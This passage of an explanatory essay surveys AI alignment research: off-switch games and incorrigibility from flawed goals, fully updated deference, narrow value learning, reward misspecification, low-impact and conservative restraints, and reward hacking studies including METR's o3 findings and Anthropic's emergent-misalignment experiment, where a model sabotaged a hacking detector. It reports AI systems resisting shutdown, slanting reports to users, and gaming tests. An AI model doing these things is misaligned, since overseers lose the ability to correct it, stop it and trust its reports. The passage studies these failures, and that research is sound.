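The argument also assumes that the true value of the action is among those the AI considers possible. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a formal restatement of the game, Nature draws the value from a set of possibilities that both players know. A real assistant gets its set of possibilities from programmers, who may leave something out or get a sign wrong.

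*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works out the effect of a sign error in an AI's programming. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now more often called an assistance game, in which a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows at the start. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal odds, while a safe action is worth 1. The AI knows these odds and should listen to the person to find out which value applies. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer typed a plus instead of a minus, in which case the AI takes the two possible values to be 2 and 54.

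The faulty AI is unsure which case it is in, but it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because both values it considers possible for that action are greater than 1. The bad case occurs 5 percent of the time, and the loss of 50 each time lowers the average by 2.5 points, more than the other 95 percent of cases can add. An off switch changes nothing if the AI decides for itself whether to obey, because it assigns zero probability to the action being harmful and so expects no benefit from stopping.

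A hard-coded rule to shut down on command did better, and the person could then earn 0.9 points on average. But the rule also failed once the faulty AI could avoid situations where it would receive the command. Carey concludes that an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, which is more than programmers can realistically arrange. People want an off switch for when the other safeguards have failed, including the designer's assumptions about what people might want.

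Subtler mistakes than a sign error can have the same result. Rohin Shah, who also wrote *What is narrow value learning?*, described one in the discussion under his *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). An AI that learns preferences needs some rule for inferring them from people's behavior. If the rule is inaccurate, which he thought quite likely, the AI will learn some other goal, and that could be catastrophic. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) makes the point with a joke in which an AI built to satisfy human preferences announces that it will cover the universe in paperclips in humans' favorite color. The AI isn't quite sure which color that is, and it would let people correct it about the color.

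### Fully updated deference

An AI may not defer for long even if the true goal is among those it considers. To explain the difficulty, Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that considers three possible goals equally likely. The AI starts to pursue the first and sees its programmers walking toward the off switch. It infers that the first goal was wrong, which leaves the other two at 50 percent each. If no compromise serves both well, and the programmers know which is right, the AI should let them switch it off and finish the job themselves, even if it is more capable than they are.

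In Ruth's case, the three goals might be a cheap repair, a lasting one and a quiet one. The assistant has been arranging the cheapest, and she reaches for the off switch. Suppose a compromise between lasting and quiet would score 4 out of 10 on her true wishes, and handling the repair herself would score 6. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But the assistant could also stay on, read her old messages until it knows which repair she wants, and arrange that. If doing so would score 9, the assistant does best by keeping her away from the switch.

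Uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to learn from Ruth, but only until it has learned enough. An AI that foresees what it will eventually learn may have a reason to resist shutdown well before then, because it can work out that it will serve the goal better later if it is still running. Arbital therefore expects a sufficiently intelligent AI with uncertain goals to be about as correctable as one that already has the fixed goal the first would end up with.

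An AI has reason to defer to people only if their actions depend on which goal is right, and in that case it can learn the goal by observing them. An AI built to believe it can't learn this way would therefore have no reason to defer. If the AI has uncertainty it can never resolve, it averages over the goals it still considers possible and treats the average as a fixed goal.

Some uncertainty can remain however long an assistant watches. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), an assistant that infers goals from behavior may remain uncertain about the true goal even when the person never makes a mistake, because every action that is best under the true goal may also be best under another. For example, Ruth may keep her Fridays free to paint or to rest. If both goals call for exactly the same calendar, an assistant that starts out considering them equally likely will still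 do so after a hundred Fridays. Ruth could tell it the answer in one sentence, so in such cases asking remains just as useful after long observation, but an assistant that only watches never gets that benefit.

Defenders of the approach reply to the main objection that if the AI has the right goal on its list and is correct that it would serve Ruth better by staying on, then switching it off is a mistake by her own standards. Harm comes only if the AI is wrong about this, perhaps because its list of goals was wrong from the start, and that is a different problem. The reply is correct, but accepting it means giving up the main attraction of uncertainty, which was that people could correct their mistakes in specifying the goal. Christiano took a similar view in a later discussion, where he thought the argument shows that uncertainty doesn't avoid the basic difficulties of learning what people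 value, although he said one could still be optimistic if the point of full updating is a long way off.

### A short horizon

Most of this literature assumes an AI that cares about the distant future. An assistant that has learned only what Ruth wants this week is safer in one respect. Staying on to learn more helps it only if it has time to use what it learns. If it would take ten days to find out which repair she wants, and its objective ends on Tuesday, it gains nothing by preventing her from switching it off.

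The same short horizon can also remove a reason for caution. In an online exchange with Wei Dai about Christiano's narrow value learning, Shah suggested that an AI unsure of its user's goals would keep options open, since this is a good way to help someone whose wishes you don't know. But he conceded that with a short enough horizon, the AI might do better to bet on the most likely goal.

Suppose Ruth is on a flight until tomorrow. The assistant thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she wants her spare hours to go to the contractor from now on, and a 30 percent chance that she wants them to go to her accountant. If it commits the hours now, the arrangement is permanent, and each day is worth 10 if it guessed right and nothing if it guessed wrong. If it keeps the hours flexible, today is worth 5 and every later day is worth 10, because she will have answered by then.

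| Days the assistant cares about | Commit to the likeliest goal | Keep the hours flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 15 |
| 7 | 49 | 65 |

An assistant whose objective ends tonight commits the hours, while one that also cares about tomorrow leaves them open. If Ruth could answer at once, the first assistant would ask her, as in the off-switch game. So a short horizon is dangerous mainly when a decision has lasting effects and the person can't be reached in time.

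Dai doubted that the AI would learn to keep options open. He compared this to a large multiplication table, which is simple for someone who understands multiplication but very hard to extend for someone who has memorized it as separate facts. The reason to keep options open depends on what they are for, which a narrow learner may not know. Shah answered that some short-term goals, such as acquiring resources, are already aimed at the long run, and that being unsure about those might be enough. He called most of this speculation.

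### Worthless dollars

Dai also asked how a narrow learner would notice that something had stopped being useful. He would stop valuing dollars if they could buy nothing, but an AI that has learned only that he values them might respond to a sudden devaluation by selling everything else he owns to get more.

Shah replied that by default the learner wouldn't notice, and that someone has to work to keep it on track. He hoped the AI could work out when it needed new information, without relying on its user to warn it. He was picturing priorities that shift slightly, so an AI could carry on as before for a while and correct itself before the errors built up. This is plausible for Ruth's meetings. If her biggest client is gradually moving to another firm, protecting that client's slots for a few more weeks will do little harm.

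A currency collapse is harder, because it can leave the learner wrong without making it unsure. If ten years of records show that Ruth prefers more dollars to fewer, the assistant may be over 99 percent confident that she still does. It then has almost nothing to gain by asking her, according to the off-switch calculation. Her past choices can't reveal the change, since she made them before it happened. To recognize that her preference has lapsed, the assistant has to know that dollars were for buying things and that they no longer buy anything.

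### Wanting to stay in control

In Christiano's approach, an AI leaves the off switch alone because its user wants the switch to work. This doesn't depend on the AI remaining unsure. Ruth's assistant learns that she wants a working off switch the same way it learns that she dislikes early starts.

This has an advantage over deference from uncertainty, because further learning strengthens it. In the off-switch table, the gain from waiting fell to zero when the assistant was 100 percent confident. But if Ruth minds being bypassed, and this costs her 3 points even when the assistant does exactly what she would have chosen, then acting at once is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and waiting is worth 10. Even a fully informed assistant would then wait, as long as Ruth errs less than 30 percent of the time.

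In his Arbital essay on narrow value learning, Christiano argued that such an AI could also keep collecting data and questioning its users as their dealings with it change, if they prefer that. That would help with the dollars, provided Ruth's wish for the assistant to check with her covers a currency collapse. He acknowledged that the AI would need a robust idea of "meaningful control". In the later discussion of fully updated deference, he thought it plausible that narrow learning would teach this preference well enough to make a clever solution unnecessary.

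Dai's doubt applies here too. He distinguished two things an AI might learn about resources. It could learn a list of useful things and what each is worth in familiar circumstances, which is fairly easy but fails in new ones, or it could learn the general idea of a resource and work out what counts as one anywhere. He didn't see how it could do the second without at least a rough idea of what people would eventually use the resources for.

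Control raises the same question. An assistant might learn that Ruth wants a working button, a log of what it did and a weekly summary, and provide all three. Suppose it now writes every summary she uses to decide whether to press the button. Whether she is still in control depends on why she wanted the button. An assistant that has learned only what she wants, and not why, could slant the summaries and still give her all three things.

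Shah expected the AI to have some of this background knowledge. It could predict that people don't want to die and would rather be happy than suffer, and use this to interpret their nearer goals without trying to maximize their long-term values. Dai compared this to a human assistant who knows roughly what the boss wants from life but doesn't set out to deliver it. Shah said this was closer to his view than any earlier description, though still slightly off. Including background knowledge makes the proposal more believable but also less narrow, because the assistant needs both a fair understanding of Ruth's long-term values and a dependable habit of not acting on them directly.

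### Collecting quotes forever

Confusing a means with an end can lead to very bad results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this with a three-state example. The first is an ordinary state with no reward, where the AI spends most of its time. The second is an instrumental goal, where the AI loses 1 point per step, and it leads to the third, a terminal goal with a large reward. After that, the AI returns to the ordinary state and has to wait a long time for another chance.

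Ruth's house can illustrate the three states. Suppose a repair has a 1 in 100 chance of coming up on an ordinary day. The assistant then spends a day collecting quotes, a nuisance that loses 1 point, and the repair is done the next day, which earns 100. If the assistant does this every time, a full cycle takes 102 days on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 a day.

Now suppose the assistant's scoring rule gives a day of collecting quotes +1 instead of −1. The error is only two points on a scale where a repair is worth 100. Finishing the repairs earns 101 points in 102 days under the faulty rule, slightly less than 1 a day, while collecting quotes forever earns exactly 1 a day. So the assistant collects quotes every day and never hires anyone. Ruth loses a point a day, the worst average result possible in this example.

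Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward with value. The reward of a state is what it is worth in itself, and its value also includes what it is likely to lead to. A day of collecting quotes has a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 points above that of an ordinary day because a repair comes next. Apart from a change of scale or starting point, they write a mixed-up score as

learned score = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

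where β is the degree of the mix-up. In Ruth's case, the assistant gets stuck once β is slightly above 2 percent. Their first theorem states that for any fixed β, however small, the same failure occurs if the final reward is large enough and the chances to earn it are rare enough. From the proof in the longer version by Marklund and colleagues, a β of 10 percent is enough whenever the reward is above 900 and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is below 1 in 30 per step.

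Reward models can pick up this mix-up from sensible human judgments. The usual way of fitting one assumes that people judge a clip of behavior only by the reward in it, but people also consider what comes next. Ruth would pick a clip in which the assistant requests a quote over one in which it does nothing, although she gets no pleasure from quotes. The second theorem covers comparisons between single steps from the same starting point. If people judge by where each step leads, and the comparisons link all the states, the reward model learns value alone with unlimited data, so β is 1. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

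Some practical evidence of this comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to pass a ladder to get a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward model, and the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The reward model gave that position a high score, presumably because people liked to see the agent there on its way to the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose reward model values short spells in which a patient resists a compulsion. Because a cured patient stops coming, the AI keeps producing these spells indefinitely and never cures anyone.

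Their last example returns to the off switch. The user's goal is for the AI to shut down, so a reward model may score steps toward shutting down highly because they are useful. The AI could then stay on to keep taking them.

The theorem about slight mix-ups covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real reward models. They expect trouble when the AI can reach the most rewarding states only rarely and can stay indefinitely in some unpleasant state that leads to them. Many human projects fit that description, since finishing is rare and preparing can go on forever.

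How far ahead the AI adds up its scores matters a great deal. In the worst mix-up, the learned score is pure value. On the day after the first quotes come in, finishing the repair scores about 99 and another day of quotes scores about 97. An assistant that looks one step ahead correctly finishes the repair. It gets stuck collecting quotes only if it adds up the scores over many days, because an endless run of 97s adds up to more than a cycle made up almost entirely of zeros. Ruth's short-term preferences are a good guide to the next step, at least while she judges it well, but they shouldn't be added up over many steps. This favors an act-based agent that works out her wishes afresh at each step over one that maximizes a stored record of them, and it is close to the reasoning behind MONA.

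Another remedy is to separate means from ends during learning. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a model of human choice that scores a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends. The developer can then estimate both from the same comparisons and train the AI on the reward alone. But perfect separation may be unrealistic, and in the three-state example even a small error causes trouble. Van Roy also recommends learning during use, when the AI can ask what a person means. King Midas would have been fine if the genie had asked whether he was sure and whether his wish included food.

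### Uncertain goals in Minecraft

For years, researchers had tried assistance games only on toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and the assistant helps by placing and breaking blocks. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block, so the assistant does well only by working out what the person is building.

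An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to build little or nothing because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. Even the best version completed only about 7 percent of the house. The AssistanceZero method separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts the probable blueprint and the person's next moves, and a search like the one in game-playing programs then uses those predictions to plan. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the person's work from 200 block actions to 158.

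The researchers then compared it with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One predicted the person's next action and took it when confident, and the other had extra training to imitate a human helper. In tests with a more realistic simulated person, these two built between 2 and 3 percent of the house. The assistant that was uncertain about the person's goal built 26 percent and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179.

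Sixteen people also built a house alone and with each of three helpers, without being told what the helpers were. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an experienced human player 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

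This is good evidence that a learner can stay unsure which of an enormous number of goals a person has and still be useful, which many researchers had thought impractical. The comparison with imitation was somewhat uneven, because the recordings of the human helper came from only nine building sessions, while AssistanceZero practiced at length with a simulated person. The simulated person also had to be realistic, since assistants trained with a perfectly efficient simulated builder did worst. That result supports Shah's warning about wrong assumptions about how behavior relates to preferences.

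The experiment is much weaker evidence about safety. The assistant couldn't ask questions or disable anything, and a wrong block was easy to remove. While trying to get PPO to work, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that such an assistant might learn to keep the person from building so that it could do the work itself. They hope to apply the full method to language models, with each chat message as a move in the game, and expect this to encourage clarifying questions. In Minecraft the blueprint also stayed the same throughout, so the assistant never had to notice that the person had changed their mind.

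## Objectives and restraints written by programmers, compared with learned ones

In most of the methods above, an AI gets its caution from what it learns about people. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to build in some of this caution as general rules that an AI could follow without knowing its user well. His view that a task AI is safer depends heavily on such rules, because a short instruction leaves so much out.

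Arbital uses the order "paint all cars pink" to show how much an order leaves unstated. The AI shouldn't paint everything it sees in case some of it counts as a car, or use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper. It mustn't run over people in the way. It should ask before developing new technology for the job. If someone presses the abort button, the AI and any machines it has built should stop. Similarly, if Ruth stops her assistant after it has scheduled 40 emails, she wants the emails to stop too.

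### Change as little as possible

A programmer could list the side effects an AI must avoid, but the list would be long and one omission could be disastrous. Arbital's *Low impact* proposes instead that the AI avoid all big side effects beyond what the job requires, whether good or bad. "Big" may be a much simpler idea than "bad", since nobody can say which effects are bad without knowing what people value. A general rule might also cover things the AI becomes able to do only later, which a list would miss.

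One version compares the result of a plan with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing:

score of a plan = value of the finished task − *k* × E[distance between the two outcomes]

where *k* sets how strongly the AI avoids changing things. This can go wrong in several ways. An AI that cures cancer could kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was, since that brings the world closer to the one in which it did nothing. On a smaller scale, an assistant that saves Ruth $200 on her roof could spend $200 on something else to keep her bank balance on its old course. Two AIs with the same task could each reason that the other would do the job anyway, so that each counts its own impact as almost zero.

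Chaotic systems such as the weather cause a different problem. Even a tiny action eventually changes the weather everywhere, so an AI that understands this may give every plan about the same enormous penalty, which then has no effect on which plan it chooses. The same AI could have behaved well in training, while its model of the world was too simple to include such effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for a definition of low impact that would hold even for a very powerful AI. According to Arbital, critics found flaws in most of Armstrong's early suggestions.

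Some side effects are part of a task's purpose. People should notice that their cars are pink, and a cure for cancer should lower the death rate. But an AI that ignores every consequence of the finished task would also ignore the effects of using paint made of tiny self-replicating machines. Yudkowsky conceded that if an AI needs to know good from bad to tell these cases apart, the rule against side effects has lost the simplicity that made it attractive.

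The size of a change can be a poor guide even in Ruth's calendar. Moving the staff lunch changes six people's plans, while canceling her trip to her daughter's recital changes one entry, so an assistant that minimized the number of changes would cancel the trip.

Researchers have since made a version of the idea work in games. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Alexander Turner and colleagues penalized an agent for changing how well it could pursue a second, randomly generated goal. In SafeLife, a grid game full of fragile patterns, the agent finished its task and avoided many side effects, although nobody had told it which patterns mattered. This supports Yudkowsky's hope that a general restraint can be useful without a full account of human values. It is little evidence of how well the penalty would restrain an AI capable of looking for loopholes in it.

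### The sixth burrito

Another of Yudkowsky's proposals concerns what counts as completing a task. Suppose someone shows an AI five burritos and five other objects and asks for a sixth burrito. The AI might learn the simplest rule that separates the two groups, and a poisonous burrito could satisfy that rule. The programmers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin to the counterexamples, but the AI might still make one that contains ricin or is radioactive.

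Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes a rule that is simple and admits as few things as possible. For example, if 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't, both "all odd numbers" and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" fit the examples. The narrower rule excludes 9^999, which has little in common with the examples except that it is odd. A conservative AI would apply the same preference to its plans. To make a burrito, it would buy ingredients and cook them rather than use molecular machines, or at least ask someone before using the machines.

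Commenters on the page asked whether an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives would achieve the same thing. Yudkowsky answered that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. The AI then lacks the information to work out what people meant, however heavy the penalty, and the best it can do is stay very close to the examples. This would help Ruth where low impact did not. If her assistant has only ever moved lunches and staff meetings, moving a recital is new, so it should check with her.

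Christiano (2016) doubted that programmers needed to build this in. He suggested giving the AI a range of possible meanings of "burrito" and having it make whatever was most likely to be a burrito. Yudkowsky replied that if some of the counterexamples were stale burritos, the AI might try to be as certain as possible by removing every trace of staleness, and make something much fresher than any normal burrito. He allowed that a wide enough range of meanings might prevent this, because it would include one under which a burrito can be too fresh.

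In a second comment from 2016, Christiano distinguished two hopes people might have. They might hope that the AI will extend the idea of a burrito to new cases as they intended, which he felt "hopeless" about. Or they might have some real process that can identify a burrito, given enough time, and hope that the AI won't make mistakes about its result. He argued that with such a process, the AI doesn't need a special rule. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy idea to learn, an AI that earns its reward from the process will learn it, because making definite burritos reliably earns the reward.

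Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a rating machine that the AI couldn't take over and that could detect poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano answered by appealing to the stronger judge described earlier, though he agreed that it looked hard to build if it had to be far more powerful than the AI it judged. He could therefore do without conservatism as a separate rule only by relying on a judge that nobody has built.

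### Good enough

A low-impact AI might still put extreme effort into making a small impact even smaller, and so find any flaw in how it measures impact. Arbital's *Mild optimization* therefore proposes an AI that would, for example, paint one car pink, decide that the result is good enough, and stop.

Telling the AI to accept any plan above some threshold doesn't guarantee this. Besides the problems described earlier, the AI may build a second AI that optimizes without limit, since that plan also passes the threshold. Yudkowsky noted that a clever enough lazy person might do much the same, because building a machine to do your work takes limited effort. Taylor's quantilizer interested him partly because it is less likely to turn itself into a full optimizer.

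He thought these restraints would work best together. An AI seemed to him much more likely to paint the car and stop if it had a small, clearly achievable task, a penalty for side effects and no incentive to perfect the result. He thought the restraints would be easier to secure because, as with the earlier burrito order, none of them requires the AI to know whether the job is a good idea.

### Big changes and important ones

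In the Arbital exchange described earlier, Christiano doubted that anyone could state a rule like "do no harm" without predicting what the user would consider harmful. If he is right, the task AI loses most of its supposed safety advantage.

Yudkowsky answered that his rule was only about size, and Christiano discussed this in the comments on *Low impact*. He imagined an AI that avoids any change it predicts a person would call problematic. This AI might not be able to learn which changes are important, but could still learn which are big. If 1 percent of big changes are important, it can at least assign each big change a 1 percent chance of being important.

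Suppose Ruth's assistant considers 100 big changes in a year, and one of them would matter to her a great deal. A hand-written rule to ask about every big change produces 100 questions. A learned system whose only information is that 1 percent of big changes matter, and which asks whenever the chance that a change matters is at least 1 percent, also produces 100 questions. With any more information about Ruth, it can skip some of them. The learned version therefore seems at least as good as the written one for deciding what to ask.

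Yudkowsky objected that people have limited time to check the AI's questions. He imagined a team of 10 checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy, or 440 in total. If the AI ranks a catastrophic act as the 1,000th most worrying item on its list, nobody looks at it that day. He expected any procedure strict enough to catch disasters to raise a huge number of false alarms, because the AI wouldn't know enough to tell disasters from harmless acts. His own proposal has a similar problem, because a rule about the size of a change doesn't distinguish the harmless big changes from the important one either.

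The comparison changes when the AI also predicts the answers, as a pseudo-genie does. An assistant that acts on Ruth's most likely answer, as with her remark about the insurance, approves all 100 changes, including the one she would have stopped. Christiano's argument strongly supports the claim that an AI can learn when to be cautious, but it doesn't show that a cautious AI can do without the person, so the task AI keeps its advantage on this point.

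Yudkowsky suggested that even if no rule can separate acceptable side effects from unacceptable ones, a measure of impact could still sort a plan's effects by size, so that people can review the largest. This requires far less understanding of people than "do no harm", but people must be available to do the review. It also doesn't help much with orders such as "win this lawsuit" or "double my sales", since almost everything that carries out such an order is a big change.

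### The track record of writing things by hand

Christiano had a more general reason for preferring learned restraints. He argued in the Arbital comments that the historical record of hand-coding is "not good" compared with that of learning. He thought AI systems should probably learn even probabilistic reasoning. He also argued that treating a vague philosophical question as a learning problem makes it precise, because it becomes a question of what earns reward in some environment. He thought researchers should first find out what learning can't handle and leave the rest to later systems that learn better. He found it strange to start by solving the individual problems by hand.

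Yudkowsky gave two reasons for working on low impact directly. He expected that people could safely build only limited AI systems, and that nobody could assume these would learn well. He also thought that if low impact has an understandable core, people who knew it could tell what a trained AI had learned. Without that knowledge, they might miss that the AI had learned a peculiar version of the rule, which works until the AI has more options and then fails, as an image classifier can fail on the right pattern of static. He doubted that anyone could safely build a powerful AI that they understood so poorly.

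Christiano's argument has held up very well as a forecast of what AI would be able to do. Modern language models learned nearly all their abilities from data, including a good sense of what most people would object to. Developers still write some restraints by hand, such as rules that block certain commands in coding agents. But the record he cited is mostly about average performance, and it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's concern because a restraint has to work in rare cases that the training data may not contain. Hand-written rules have also returned in one important part of AI training, because developers now use programs to score much of models' work.

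### A good score for a bad traffic jam

Programmers usually write a reward function around something easy to measure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of a traffic system scored on the average speed of all the cars. Faster traffic usually gets people where they are going sooner, but the self-driving cars under the system's control can raise the score by blocking a highway on-ramp.

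Suppose there are 40 cars on the highway and 5 on the ramp. If the 5 merge, everyone slows to 20 meters per second. If the car at the front of the ramp stops instead, the 40 drive at 30 meters per second and the 5 stand still, so the average speed is 40 × 30 / 45, or about 26.7 meters per second. Now suppose the measure is the time the cars take to cover a 3-kilometer stretch, and the blocked cars need half an hour to get through.

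| | Cars merge | Ramp blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (the written score) | 20 m/s | 26.7 m/s |
| Average travel time | 150 seconds | 289 seconds |

The score, which rewards speed, goes up by a third while the average journey takes almost twice as long. The programmers made no typing error, but higher speed had meant shorter journeys in every situation they thought of, and the system found one where it didn't.

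Alexander Pan and colleagues studied this example and others in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). More capable agents often scored higher on the written objective but did worse at the real goal than less capable ones. In some cases the behavior changed abruptly once an agent passed a certain level of ability. A programmer who tests the objective on a weak agent may therefore see nothing wrong.

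### Letting people choose instead

Christiano and his colleagues tried to do without a written score in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They fitted a reward model to people's choices between clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long. The reward model kept learning while the agent trained, because the agent's new behavior supplied more clips. They mainly showed people pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed.

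On simulated robot tasks, agents trained on about 700 human choices nearly matched agents trained on the written score. In one task, a four-legged robot did better with human choices than with choices generated automatically from the written score. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and their judgment was more useful than the written score's crude bonus for staying upright. A person also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, by making about 900 choices in less than an hour.

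The results on seven Atari games, with about 5,500 human choices each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, agents did better with the learned reward than with the written one. The game gives points for passing other cars, which an untrained agent seldom manages by luck, but people also rewarded the agent for getting close to passing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents with learned rewards improved a lot but never caught up with those trained on the score. In Q*bert, an agent trained on human choices couldn't get past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

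In most of these tests the researchers measured success by the written score, so they were testing whether people's choices can replace a score that is already right. A learned reward would have got no credit for correcting a bad score. Another experiment was more relevant to safety, although it used choices generated from the game's score rather than human ones. When the reward model learned only from clips collected at the start of training, a Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless repetitive rallies. The reward model needed new choices about the agent's later behavior to stay useful.

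Leike, Krueger and colleagues made the strongest case for learned rewards in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They hoped that a good enough reward model would prevent unwanted side effects, attempts to disable an off switch, cheating when nobody is watching, and every other failure caused by a badly specified goal. Yudkowsky's separate restraints would then be unnecessary, because the reward model would give low scores to whatever people don't want.

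Their argument assumes that an AI can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They also pointed out that if there is any acceptable way for an AI to behave, some reward function would produce that behavior, but this doesn't show that people's choices will lead to that function. The work on reward-model overoptimization described earlier shows what happens when those choices lead to a function that is only close to it.

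### Reading the written score as a clue

A written score also contains information, even if it is wrong. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that the designer chose a score that works well in the situations they had in mind:

P(written score | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behavior that the score produces in those situations)

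A larger β means a more careful designer. The AI can use Bayes' rule to infer, from the score it received, the goals the designer might have had.

In one example, a designer writes a score for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that takes the score literally may drive straight through, because the score doesn't penalize lava. The alternative robot infers nothing about lava from the score, because its behavior in the situations the designer considered would have been the same whatever value the score gave lava. If it also plans for the worst of the goals it considers plausible, it goes around.

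Ruth's assistant could use the same reasoning. Suppose its developers wrote a score that rewards settling meeting requests quickly, and tested it on office calendars with no medical appointments. When the assistant finds that Ruth has a hospital appointment on Tuesday, it should infer that the score was not designed to measure the value of moving one, and leave the appointment alone.

This resembles Yudkowsky's conservatism, but it comes from reasoning about the designer. Both make the AI wary of harmless new things. The AI must also know which situations the designer had in mind, and be able to tell lava from dirt. And it assumes that the score worked well in those situations, so if the designer's test roads included the on-ramp, the AI would wrongly conclude that the designer didn't mind the jam.

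Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deal with that case by combining a written score with human choices. Their method keeps the written score and learns a correction:

repaired score = written score + learned correction

People compare the behavior of an agent trained on the current score with that of a safe reference system, such as cars following simple driving rules. The method is designed to leave the written score unchanged where it matches their preferences. Where it doesn't, the method favors lowering the score of the behavior they rejected over raising the score of the one they chose. In the traffic example, people would reject the blocked ramp, and subtracting 10 points would reduce its score from 26.7 to 16.7, below the 20 for merging. The method then trains a new agent on the repaired score and repeats the process.

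They compared this with learning a reward from scratch on the same tasks, where the written score leads to reward hacking. The repaired score consistently matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than a reward learned from scratch. Since the researchers measured success by a hidden true goal, the result bears on safety as well as performance. But a formula based on that true goal generated the "human" choices, so the simulated judges had no blind spots. The method also needs a reference system that already behaves acceptably.

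### Using software tests as the reward

Developers of language models now rely heavily on programs that check a model's work and reward the model if the work passes. The program might compare a math answer with the known solution or run tests on software. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such rewards wherever a task allows them. The program gives the same work the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, and a model can't raise its score through flattery the way it can with a learned judge. Developers can also see exactly what they are rewarding.

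Models can also cheat by exploiting the program that scores them. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, looked for reward hacking by OpenAI's model o3. It found hacking in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 percent) on one set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) on a larger set of more general tasks. METR suggested that the difference arose because the model could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one research task, o3 was supposed to speed up a calculation. Its program instead searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring program had already worked out, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing.

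Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured cheating more directly in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They altered software tests to contradict the user's instructions, so that a model could pass only by ignoring those instructions. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of these impossible tasks. These rates come from conditions that make cheating tempting or easy to spot, so they don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary use. The models are also more than a year old.

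Researchers were still working out how to measure reward hacking in 2026. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty reward programs, cites a new benchmark for reward hacking by AI agents that use tools. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out that earlier studies had to infer hacking from separate tests or individual examples, because nobody has the true reward for each piece of a model's work.

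In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that cheating on software tests can cause problems beyond the program being tested. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat made a program exit with a success signal before the tests could fail it.

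Once the model had learned to cheat on software tests, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 percent of the time. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

A small change to the instructions prevented most of the spread. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as much as before, but misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. A likely explanation is that rewarding a model for behavior it has learned to treat as wrong makes other wrong behavior more likely, and that permission prevents this. The researchers had set out to produce a model that cheats, so the 12 percent is not an estimate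 for models that people use. Still, the finding suggests that a programmer who leaves a gap in a test may also make the assistant worse for Ruth, who never asked it to write software.

### Written and learned checkers on the same problems

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that use written and learned rewards on the same task and also look for cheating. The task was solving math problems, and the written rules compared a model's answer with the correct one. More than 99 percent of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, for example when a model wrote "3 hours" and the listed solution was "180 minutes". They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, and one set of rules rejected over half of the correct answers to a set of science questions.

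The researchers then had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. They tried an ordinary model and a version of it that they had trained to check answers better. The model being trained on math averaged 41.0 on six math benchmarks before training, and the table gives the best average it reached with each checker.

| Checker used in training | Best average score | Did the model learn to fool it? |
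|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 55.0 | Not reported |
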